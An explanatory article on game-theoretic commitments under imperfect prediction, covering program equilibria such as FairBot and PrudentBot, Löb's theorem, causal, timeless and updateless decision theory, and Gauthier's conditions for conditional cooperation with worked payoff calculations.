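# Committing to Defect or to Cooperate Conditionally When Opponents Are Imperfectly Predicted

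## What are the two commitments, and what can a player be unsure of?

In game theory, a commitment is a choice that a player fixes in advance and cannot take back. It is useful mostly because other players adjust once they learn of it, so a player can benefit from committing to an action it won't want to take when the time comes. Two players who meet only once could each commit to unconditional defection, which means defecting against everybody, or to conditional cooperation, which means cooperating with an opponent they expect to cooperate in return and defecting otherwise. The choice between the two is fairly well understood when each player can read the other's commitment without error, but players seldom can. When prediction is imperfect, the better commitment depends on which game they are playing and what they are unsure of.

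### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can stay silent or confess. The prosecutor's terms make confessing better for each suspect whatever the accomplice does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story about the prisoners for an audience of psychologists.

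Four letters stand for the payoffs: T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. A game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S. With the values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and with Row's payoff written first, the table is:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

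If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. Row can work this out from its own payoffs, without knowing what Column wants or whether Column is rational. Column can reason the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

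Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Swerving is cooperating and driving on is defecting. If both drive on, they crash, so mutual defection is now the worst outcome and the order becomes T > R > S > P:

| Chicken | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

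Neither action dominates, because driving on is the best reply to a driver who swerves (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), while swerving is the best reply to one who drives on (1 rather than 0). If a driver can only guess what the other will do, and the other drives on with probability q, swerving yields 2 − q on average and driving on yields 3 − 3q. Driving on is therefore better when q is below one half.

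The tables differ only in the order of the two lowest payoffs, but that order determines whether a player loses by punishing a defector. Suppose a player knows that the other will defect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting in return earns 1 and cooperating earns 0, so even a selfish player would punish the defector. In Chicken, defecting in return earns 0 and cooperating earns 1, so punishing the defector lowers the player's own payoff.

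### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

An action is a single move, either to cooperate or to defect. A policy is a rule that fixes the move in advance for each thing the player might learn about its opponent. The distinction matters only if someone can see or predict policies. A responsive opponent predicts the player's policy and bases its own action on that prediction, so choosing a different policy can change what the opponent does.

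Dominance reasoning does not work here because it compares two actions while holding the other player's action fixed, within one column of the table. A change of policy may also change the other player's action, and so move the player to a different column.

David Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart, and each could help the other with the harvest. The second farmer sees what the first has done before deciding, so he has four possible plans: help regardless, refuse regardless, imitate the first farmer, or do the opposite. Against an imitator, the first farmer gets 2 by helping and 1 by refusing. Against a farmer who refuses regardless, he gets 0 by helping and 1 by refusing. The first farmer therefore no longer has a dominant move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But the dilemma remains if the second farmer is free to decide on the day. Once he has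 been helped, he gets 3 by refusing and 2 by helping, so he will refuse. The first farmer foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. Imitation is useful only if the second farmer cannot abandon it and the first farmer knows that.

A conditional cooperator in effect promises to cooperate with cooperators and threatens to defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat is easy to keep, but the player is tempted to break the promise because doing so pays 3 instead of 2. The same temptation exists in Chicken, where the threat is also hard to carry out because it means taking 0 when 1 is available. Unconditional defection hardly requires a commitment in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Chicken the player must be truly ready to crash if the opponent also defects.

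### Programs as commitments

An intention alone is a poor commitment, because the player may drop it. The philosopher Peter Danielson therefore treats a conditional strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and asks which kind someone would want to design. Much of the later literature takes the same approach. In a program game, also known as an open-source game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. The payoffs are those of the original game. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) observes that inspecting code allows credible commitments that the ordinary game rules out.

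The simplest programs ignore their input. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) assume in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that players may always submit such constant programs. In the two games here, these are DefectBot, which always defects, and CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Committing to defect unconditionally means submitting DefectBot.

Conditional cooperation comes in several forms. CliqueBot cooperates only if the opponent's code matches its own character for character. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. A program of this sort should be unexploitable, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines as never cooperating while the opponent defects. Some rules that sound reasonable don't define a program. If one player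 resolves to do the same as the other, and the other resolves to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both resolve to do the same as the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy the rules, and the rules don't determine which occurs.

Conditional cooperators can differ in how they treat a player that always cooperates. David Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone who would cooperate with it, including CooperateBot. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator" cooperates only when the other player's cooperation depends on its own, so it defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, while Gauthier's player gets 2. Both defect against DefectBot.

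Neither DefectBot nor a conditional cooperator of Gauthier's kind dominates the other. Suppose the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma can read each other perfectly. Against CooperateBot, DefectBot earns 3 and the conditional cooperator earns 2. Against DefectBot, each earns 1. Against a second conditional cooperator, DefectBot still earns 1, while the conditional cooperator earns 2 if the two recognise each other. Which policy does better therefore depends on who the opponents are and how well they read other players. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), defection is dominant when the players are opaque to each other, and the game changes once they can read each other.

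Duclaux and colleagues offer one way to model the cases between a fully opaque opponent and a perfectly readable one. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted, and a "transparency map" assigns a belief to each program the opponent could actually submit. If every program produces certainty about itself, the result is the ordinary program game. If every program produces the same belief, the player learns nothing and is back to choosing a bare action. Intermediate cases include an AI model that others can query but whose weights they cannot see, and an opponent about which the player knows only the company that built it. Because the map is fixed, two opponents that produce the same belief get the same treatment every time, so the map represents an inability to tell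 some opponents apart better than it represents random error.

### Three decision theories

Philosophers disagree about whether a player should ever cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when its choice has no physical influence on the other player's. Under causal decision theory, a player picks the action with the best expected effects. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this view with Newcomb's Problem. A player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable Predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it foresaw that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the player would take both. The causal theorist takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one. The same reasoning leads a player to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even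 against an exact copy of itself.

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's alternative. His one-sentence version in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) begins, "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". If an opponent runs the same computation or predicts its result, a player who follows TDT treats their own choice as also settling the opponent's result or prediction. TDT does not treat every correlation this way. If a gene made people both chew gum and fall ill, for example, refusing gum would not change whether someone had the gene.

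Yudkowsky's rule for the one-shot dilemma is to cooperate if doing so makes the opponent's cooperation sufficiently more likely. The payoffs determine what "sufficiently" means. Let p be the chance that the opponent cooperates if the player does, and q the chance that it cooperates if the player defects. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Cooperation pays when

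p − q > 1/2.

A causal decision theorist whose choice has no physical influence on the opponent sets p equal to q. The difference is then zero, so defection is better however likely the opponent is to cooperate. In Chicken, swerving is better when 1 + p > 3q. This can hold even when p equals q, so a causal decision theorist will sometimes swerve.

People disagree about how often p and q differ between strangers. Wei Dai doubted that two programs that cannot inspect each other have much reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who confidently predicts that the other side will defect is already guessing at its reasoning, and that such guesses also create dependence. The rule needs a value for p − q, which neither position provides.

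Updateless decision theory (UDT) grew out of Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A player who follows it chooses the policy that looked best before they observed anything, and sticks to it afterwards. Dai's example is a bet on a fair coin. On heads, a predictor asks the player for $100. On tails, it pays the player $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have paid on heads. A player who reasons only from having seen heads keeps the $100. An updateless player pays, because with a reliable predictor the policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. Crashing into a driver who refuses to swerve is similarly a loss at the moment of acting, but it may still be part of a good policy.

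The disagreement between these theories matters less for commitments than one might expect. Yudkowsky notes that under all of them, a player should irrevocably resolve to take one box if it can do so before the Predictor looks, because the resolution then causes the Predictor to fill the box. Submitting a program that the opponent will read also physically affects what the opponent does, so a causal decision theorist can willingly submit a conditional cooperator. The theories disagree again when nobody reads the program, or when the choice comes after the prediction. Anthony DiGiovanni, commenting on *responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game*, warns against treating these cases alike. A player that commits when doing so affects other people's predictions need not act the same way when it doesn't, and may do much worse if it does.

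### Five kinds of uncertainty

"Imperfect prediction" covers several quite different kinds of ignorance. A player may be unsure of any of the following:

1. Whether the other player will read its policy correctly. A conditional cooperator submits honest code, and an opponent that compares texts character by character rejects it over one extra space.
2. Whether the opponent hides what it will do. Two people each design a program that will end by playing one Prisoner's Dilemma with its code concealed, and either of them could slip in an exception that defects in that game.
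3. Which kind of opponent it faces. In a three-player game of Dai's, a program knows that its opponent is equally likely to be one that reasons as it does or one that an outsider has submitted.
4. What a known program will output. Yudkowsky imagines calculators on Mars and Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456; someone who has not done the sum can know everything about the machines except what they will display.
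5. Whether the other player believes its threat. A driver in Chicken has truly resolved to crash rather than yield, but the other driver reflects that yielding would pay 1 instead of 0, and suspects a bluff.

Uncertainty about what a known program will output is called logical uncertainty, and better inspection does not remove it. A player with perfect access to the opponent's code would know exactly which program it was facing, but might still lack the time or proof power to work out what that program does. Doubt about threats arises mainly in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent has every reason to believe that a player will defect against a defector, but may reasonably doubt the player's promise to cooperate.

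## Why does conditional cooperation beat defection when programs are fully visible?

Suppose first that each program receives its opponent's full source code and has enough time to work out what that code will do. DefectBot then earns less against a conditional cooperator than another conditional cooperator can.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest conditional cooperator is CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The economist Preston McAfee described it in 1984 with a formula in the mathematical theory of computation, and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, independently proposed a version written in BASIC (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014, *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*). Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at the same program and gave the subject its name.

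A program can check for copies of itself using a technique called quining, in which it stores part of its text and uses that part to rebuild the rest. It cannot simply contain its own full text, because that text would have to contain another copy, and so on.

A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Suppose Column submits CliqueBot. If Row submits CliqueBot too, both programs cooperate and Row gets R = 2. If Row submits anything else, CliqueBot defects, and Row gets P = 1 by defecting or S = 0 by cooperating. Even DefectBot, which does as well as any alternative, lowers Row's payoff from 2 to 1. Row can't get T = 3, because CliqueBot cooperates only with a copy of itself, which cooperates back.

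The same program also sustains cooperation in Chicken, where Row loses even more by switching to DefectBot. Both drivers would then crash, and Row's payoff would fall from 2 to 0. Row's best alternative is to swerve and get 1. Column's program would crash rather than yield to a DefectBot, but Row can see this in the code and so has no reason to switch to one.

CliqueBot's weakness is that it requires the two programs' texts to match exactly. If Row adds a comment to the code, a note for human readers that the computer ignores, the texts no longer match. Both programs then defect and each player gets 1, as two DefectBots would. Either player could restore cooperation by switching to the other's version, but if both switch at once, the texts still differ.

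Differences like this are hard to avoid. The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed in Filan's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), points out that one player might write "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but if they write their programs separately, perhaps at different times, they can't rely on the texts matching. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents, but that only helps with opponents its author thought of.

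Robustness, the property that CliqueBot lacks, is surprisingly hard to define. One possible test is whether cooperation survives any change to the code that leaves the program's behaviour the same. The online draft *loebian cooperation version 2* notes that CliqueBot passes this test trivially. Adding a comment changes CliqueBot's behaviour, because the new version cooperates with the new text and defects against the old one, so the test doesn't cover that change. Oesterheld says that researchers still treat robustness as an intuitive notion and usually leave it out of their formal definitions.

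### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot avoids the problem because it looks for a proof of what the opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written.

The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms also cover statements about what a program will output. A proof is a finite list of steps that a computer can check, and FairBot can go through the possible proofs one by one. No real program could search them all, but versions of FairBot with a high enough limit on proof length behave the same way here.

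FairBot quickly proves that CooperateBot cooperates, because CooperateBot's code returns "cooperate" whatever its input. FairBot cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. For the same reason, no opponent can exploit FairBot, which cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent cooperates too.

Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this result is less obvious. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, but the other's action depends on the same kind of search. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, and one might expect this circularity to make both programs defect. The first proof that they cooperate, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, relies on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

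By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X, then they also prove X. The axioms cannot prove this condition for every statement, even though anyone who trusts arithmetic will believe that every provable statement is true. If they did, they would prove everything, including 1 = 2.

To apply the theorem, call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2, and let X be the statement that both of them cooperate.

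1. Assume for the moment that X has a proof.
2. A proof that both programs cooperate can easily be extended into a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates. FairBot 1 will find that proof, so it will cooperate.
3. FairBot 2 will likewise find a proof that FairBot 1 cooperates, so it will cooperate too.
4. Therefore, if X is provable, X is true. Nothing so far establishes that X actually is provable.
5. Steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, so the axioms are strong enough to prove the conclusion of step 4.
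6. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove X. A proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The last step relies on Löb's theorem, whose proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then X is true". Suppose that S is provable. Then the axioms prove S, and they also prove that S is provable, because checking a proof is a calculation. Together, these give a proof of X. So if S is provable, X is provable, and by step 4 X is also true. This is what S states, so the reasoning is itself a proof of S. S is therefore provable, and X follows.

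The same argument does not show that two FairBots defect, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation and would not act on a proof that both defect. Duclaux and colleagues study a mirror image called CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the same six steps with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

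They also showed that DupocBot, the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length, exploits CupodBot when both have the same limit. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. Swapping the two actions turns each program into the other, so one must cooperate while the other defects. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. Cooperation depends on which action a program needs a proof for, and cooperating by default can backfire.

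Two FairBots form a program equilibrium, as two CliqueBots do. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no program can get 3 against it. The most a program can get is 2, and DefectBot gets only 1. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself that contain different comments or are written in another programming language. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots can cooperate even when they search for proofs from different axioms, as long as the two sets of axioms have enough in common.

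Instead of searching for proofs, a program could run the opponent's code and copy the result, but two such programs would run each other forever. *Math for AI safety* describes a remedy in which each program occasionally acts without running the other. If it cooperates on those occasions, the chain of simulations eventually ends in cooperation and every program along the chain copies it. The drawback is that a defector occasionally gets 3.

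### PrudentBot

FairBot, like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates even with CooperateBot, although defecting would earn it one more point. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to gain that point. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot.

PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, which fails the first test, and against CooperateBot, which fails the second. FairBot passes both tests because it defects against DefectBot and because the argument from Löb's theorem also works between FairBot and PrudentBot. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reasons.

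PrudentBot's second test needs an axiom beyond those of Peano Arithmetic. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, one has to prove that FairBot's search will fail, which means proving that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic never yield the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". Inconsistent axioms would yield every statement, so the proof requires that Peano Arithmetic be consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore takes that consistency as an extra axiom, without which it would defect against its own copies.

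PrudentBot checks how its opponent would act towards DefectBot, even though DefectBot isn't playing, so that it can tell FairBot from CooperateBot. A program can't distinguish the two by how they act towards it if both provably cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program which considers only how the opponent acts towards it cannot provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot.

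Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue against the view, which many people will share, that FairBot's generosity to CooperateBot is a virtue. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put them in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks they owe it to the virus to infect their friends. The example is less convincing when the CooperateBot belongs to a person who will be left with 0. But a player who cares about that person's loss has different payoffs, and may not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

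PrudentBot also has a strategic advantage over FairBot. Against an opponent who submits FairBot, a player gets 2 by submitting either FairBot or CooperateBot, and so has no incentive to keep its cooperation conditional. If players drift towards CooperateBot, they can again gain by defecting. Against PrudentBot, CooperateBot gets 0 and a conditional cooperator gets 2, so players don't drift towards CooperateBot.

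### What each program earns

The table gives Row's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma for three programs against three opponents:

| Row submits | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 |

FairBot earns one point less than DefectBot against CooperateBot and one point more against FairBot. Suppose the shares of CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots among opponents are c, d and f. On average, DefectBot earns 3c + d + f and FairBot earns 2c + d + 2f, so FairBot does better when f is greater than c. The share of DefectBots doesn't affect which program does better, because both earn 1 against them.

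Against CooperateBots, DefectBots and FairBots, PrudentBot earns 3c + d + 2f, which is never less than DefectBot's payoff and is higher whenever there are any FairBots. If half the opponents are CooperateBots, a fifth are DefectBots and the rest are FairBots, DefectBot averages 2.0, FairBot 1.8 and PrudentBot 2.3. So FairBot can earn less than DefectBot even when every program is fully visible, if there are enough CooperateBots for DefectBot to exploit.

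None of these programs refers to the payoffs, so they act the same way in Chicken. Every 1 in the table becomes 0, and PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot against a FairBot grows from one point to two. However, all three programs crash against DefectBot, where swerving would earn 1. A program that swerves against DefectBot would earn that point, but it would also give an opponent a reason to submit DefectBot, which would earn 3 against it.

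### Mutual defection is still an equilibrium

Visible code makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does not rule out defection. If Column submits DefectBot, Row's program cannot change what Column does, and Row does better by defecting. DefectBot is therefore as good a reply as any. The same reasoning applies to Column, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues give the general rule that any pair of actions that is an equilibrium of the original game remains one when players submit programs that always take those actions. In Chicken, these are the pairs in which one driver always drives on and the other always swerves.

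Many other outcomes are possible too. Tennenholtz extended the exact-copy program by replacing mutual cooperation with any agreed pair of strategies, including randomized ones, and making each program punish a player who submits anything else. A program equilibrium can then produce any payoffs that such a pair of strategies yields, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure while being punished. That minimum is 1 in both standing examples. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's program could always cooperate while Column's cooperated only half the time. Row would average 1 and Column 2.5, and Row would still gain nothing by switching to DefectBot. The players' ability to read each other's code doesn't determine which of these equilibria they should choose.

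Mutual defection may be the less stable outcome. FairBot and DefectBot both earn 1 against DefectBot, so a player who expects to meet DefectBot loses nothing by submitting FairBot, and gains if the opponent turns out to be FairBot. In a population of mostly DefectBots, a few FairBots would do better than the rest because they earn 2 when they meet each other.

Duclaux and colleagues tested this with a set of eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. The set had equilibria in which everyone cooperates, equilibria in which everyone defects, and one in between, where both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. They then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation with the eight programs, and 97.5% did with a set of ten. However, the starting populations were random mixtures that already contained conditional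 cooperators. A population of only DefectBots would never change in this kind of simulation, because it would contain no other program that could spread.

### No program is best against everyone

No program is best against every possible opponent, not even PrudentBot, which does at least as well as DefectBot and FairBot against every opponent in the table. For any program a player might submit, somebody could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. The player would then get at most 1, while a slightly different program that defected would get 3.

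Such an opponent seems unfair because it singles out one program by name, but Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which responds only to behaviour. TrollBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with DefectBot, and otherwise defects. DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot all get 1 against it, while CooperateBot gets 2. The best reply is a program that cooperates with DefectBot and defects against TrollBot, for a payoff of 3. But that program gets 0 against DefectBot, where defecting would have earned 1, so no program can do as well as possible against both.

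Chicken poses a further obstacle because the best reply is always to do the opposite of the other driver. A program therefore never plays its best reply against an opponent that works out its move and makes the same one. Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proves more generally that no computer program will always play the right strategy given its opponent's choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma avoids this problem only because defecting is the best reply to either action.

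How much this matters depends on which opponents a player is likely to meet. Barasz and colleagues think PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, because people have obvious reasons to write programs like DefectBot or FairBot and no obvious reason to write TrollBot. That seems right, but it is hard to turn into a definition of a reasonable opponent, since PrudentBot also bases its choice on how others treat DefectBot. It differs from TrollBot mainly in rewarding programs that defect against DefectBot. Some difficult opponents are also not perverse. Barasz and colleagues construct a series of ever slower variants of FairBot, and find that PrudentBot fails to establish mutual cooperation with the slowest of them, as does any program of its type that defects against DefectBot.

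## How reliable must recognition be before conditional cooperation pays?

FairBot never cooperates with a defector, because it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. People judge each other on much weaker evidence, such as a facial expression or a record of past promises, and so does a program that sees only part of its opponent's code. A conditional cooperator with such evidence will sometimes fail to recognise another conditional cooperator and sometimes mistake a defector for a cooperator. If these mistakes happen at fixed rates, we can calculate when conditional cooperation still earns more than unconditional defection.

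### Gauthier's condition

The calculation comes from Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which argues that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements. Gauthier was answering the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees no reason to keep a promise when he would gain more by breaking it. In Gauthier's terms, the Fool is a "straightforward maximiser", who does whatever is best for himself given what the others are doing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, this always means defecting. Gauthier calls a conditional cooperator a "constrained maximiser".

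Gauthier begins with two simpler comparisons, which Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out in full. Suppose a share r of the other players are conditional cooperators and the rest are defectors. If the conditional cooperators cooperate with a player whatever its disposition, a defector averages 3r + (1 − r), or 1 + 2r, and a conditional cooperator averages 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, so defection looks better. But if everyone can see everyone else's disposition, a defector gets only 1 from each player, as DefectBot does against FairBot, while a conditional cooperator still averages 1 + r. Gauthier rejects the first comparison because conditional cooperators do not cooperate with people they know to be defectors.

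The other comparison works only if players can read each other perfectly. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006) reports that Gauthier relied on this assumption in an earlier essay without stating it, and that the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out. Gauthier responded by making his players "translucent", meaning that others can identify their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

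Two rates describe how translucent the players are. The recognition rate, a, is the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate. The false acceptance rate, f, is the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for another conditional cooperator. In Gauthier's version the defector must also recognise its victim, but a player that defects against everybody does not need to.

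Every player can count on P, the payoff for mutual defection, unless somebody cooperates. A conditional cooperator meets another with probability r, and with probability a they recognise each other and it gains R − P. It meets a defector with probability 1 − r, and with probability f it cooperates by mistake and loses P − S. Its average payoff is therefore

P + r·a·(R − P) − (1 − r)·f·(P − S).

A defector gains T − P whenever it meets a conditional cooperator and fools it, so it averages

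P + r·f·(T − P).

Conditional cooperation is the better commitment when

r·a·(R − P) > r·f·(T − P) + (1 − r)·f·(P − S).

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, this becomes r·a > 2r·f + (1 − r)·f. Dividing both sides by r·f gives

a/f > 1 + 1/r.

A player who guesses at random accepts cooperators and defectors equally often, so its ratio is 1, and that is never enough. The last column of this table covers the case in which players miss cooperators exactly as often as they accept defectors, so that a is 1 − f:

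| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | a/f must exceed | Equal error rates must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 1/12 |

Suppose that half of the players are conditional cooperators, who recognise each other 80% of the time and accept 20% of defectors. The ratio of these two rates is 4, and conditional cooperators earn an average payoff of 1.3, against 1.2 for defectors. If they accept 30% of defectors instead, the ratio falls to about 2.7, and conditional cooperators average 1.25 against the defectors' 1.3.

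These requirements are fairly easy to meet when most people are conditional cooperators, since a player can be wrong almost a third of the time. They are much harder to meet when conditional cooperators are rare, because each one has few chances to gain from recognising another and many chances to be fooled.

### Why it is worse to accept a defector than to miss a cooperator

If conditional cooperators never accept a defector, f is zero and so is the right-hand side of Gauthier's inequality. Conditional cooperation then does better than defection if conditional cooperators recognise each other even occasionally. When they fail to, they only miss a gain that a defector could not have had either. A player that recognises only one in a hundred of its own kind still averages slightly more than 1, while a defector gets exactly 1. If it never recognises any, the two policies tie.

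Even a few false acceptances can eliminate the advantage of conditional cooperation. When one player in ten is a conditional cooperator, a recognition rate of 50% and a false acceptance rate of 5% give a ratio of 10, just short of the 11 required.

A conditional cooperator might therefore want a strict test, even one that rejects many cooperators. Suppose again that half the players are conditional cooperators, and that a lenient test accepts 90% of them and 35% of defectors. Conditional cooperators earn an average of 1.275 and defectors 1.35. With a strict test that accepts 40% of cooperators and 5% of defectors, these averages fall to 1.175 and 1.05. Conditional cooperation is now the better commitment, although it earns less than before, because the strict test lowers conditional cooperators' average by 0.1 and defectors' by 0.3.

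That result depends on everyone adopting the strict test, because f measures different players' mistakes in the inequality's two terms. In r·f·(T − P), f is the rate at which other players would mistakenly accept this player if it were a defector. In (1 − r)·f·(P − S), f is the rate at which this player mistakenly accepts defectors. When nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, the decision depends on whether others would catch the player defecting, and the player's own judgement hardly matters. Its own judgement matters most when nearly everyone is a defector.

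Gauthier advises people to get better at judging character. In a passage that Esmaeili quotes, he argues that constraint may not benefit people who neglect this skill, but that the neglect, not the constraint, is irrational. This is less persuasive where cooperators are common. One person's careful judgement then protects them from very few defectors, and most of the benefit goes to everybody else, because careful judgement makes defection less rewarding. Uzan-Milofsky also complains that Gauthier says little about how people acquire the skill.

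Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case in which one conditional cooperator recognises another but is not recognised in return. The first then cooperates and the second defects, although neither meant to exploit anyone. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model.

With the standing payoffs, including it actually helps conditional cooperation. Suppose that each of two conditional cooperators recognises the other with probability s, independently. Both cooperate with probability s², both defect with probability (1 − s)², and otherwise one gets 3 and the other 0. Each averages

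2s² + 3s(1 − s) + (1 − s)² = 1 + s.

If the one-sided cases had counted as mutual defection, the average would have been only 1 + s². The actual average is higher because the two players share three points when one exploits the other, but only two when both defect. Gauthier's threshold stays the same, with s in place of a, so the limit of one third applies to each player's own error rate, not to the rate at which pairs fail.

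Accidental exploitation is more serious when the payoff for cooperating alone is very low. If S is −5 and the other payoffs are unchanged, two conditional cooperators average 1 − 4s + 5s², which is more than 1 only if s is above 0.8. Conditional cooperators who recognise each other 70% of the time would therefore do worse than defectors, even if they never mistook a defector for a cooperator. Failing to recognise cooperators is safe only if the failures are mutual or being exploited isn't too bad. Unexploitable programs such as FairBot meet the first, stricter condition.

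Recognition must also be more reliable when there is less to gain from cooperating. If R were 1.5 instead of 2 and half the players were conditional cooperators, a/f would have to exceed 6 instead of 3. Gauthier would have people cooperate only on terms close to fair, which he calls being narrowly compliant. He reasons that others will offer the worst possible terms to anyone known to accept any improvement on mutual defection. With poor terms, it also takes fewer mistakes to wipe out the gain.

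In Chicken, a conditional cooperator that accepts a defector by mistake gains a point, because it swerves instead of crashing. The condition becomes

2r·a + (1 − r)·f > 3r·f.

When r is close to 1, a/f only needs to exceed 1.5. When r is one half, any recognition better than guessing is enough, and when r is below one quarter, conditional cooperation wins however bad recognition is. But these thresholds assume that the other drivers' policies are fixed, and a driver who is easy to fool encourages others to defect.

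### Players who must treat everyone alike

A conditional cooperator must be able to cooperate with some people and defect against others. In Uzan-Milofsky's example, a group of athletes agree not to take steroids before a race, and one of them comes to suspect a single competitor. The athlete can't take steroids against that competitor and stay clean against the rest. Roads and lighthouses pose a similar problem, since it is hard to stop one defector from using them. Other players have to treat everyone alike because they know nothing about the opponent they face.

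Such a player can only cooperate or defect, but cooperating may still be the better choice if enough opponents can predict what it will do. Suppose a share c of opponents are responsive. They choose whichever action they expect from the player, and their predictions are right with probability q. The rest always defect.

If the player cooperates, it gets 2 from responsive opponents who predict this correctly and 0 from everyone else, for an average of 2cq. If it defects, it gets 3 from responsive opponents who wrongly expect cooperation and 1 from everyone else. A share c(1 − q) of opponents make that mistake, so the average is 1 + 2c(1 − q). Cooperating is better when 2cq > 1 + 2c(1 − q), which simplifies to

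c(2q − 1) > 1/2.

With perfect prediction, conditional cooperation pays only if more than half of opponents are responsive. If predictions are right 90% of the time, the share must exceed 62.5%. If they are right 75% of the time, the player only breaks even, even when every opponent is responsive.

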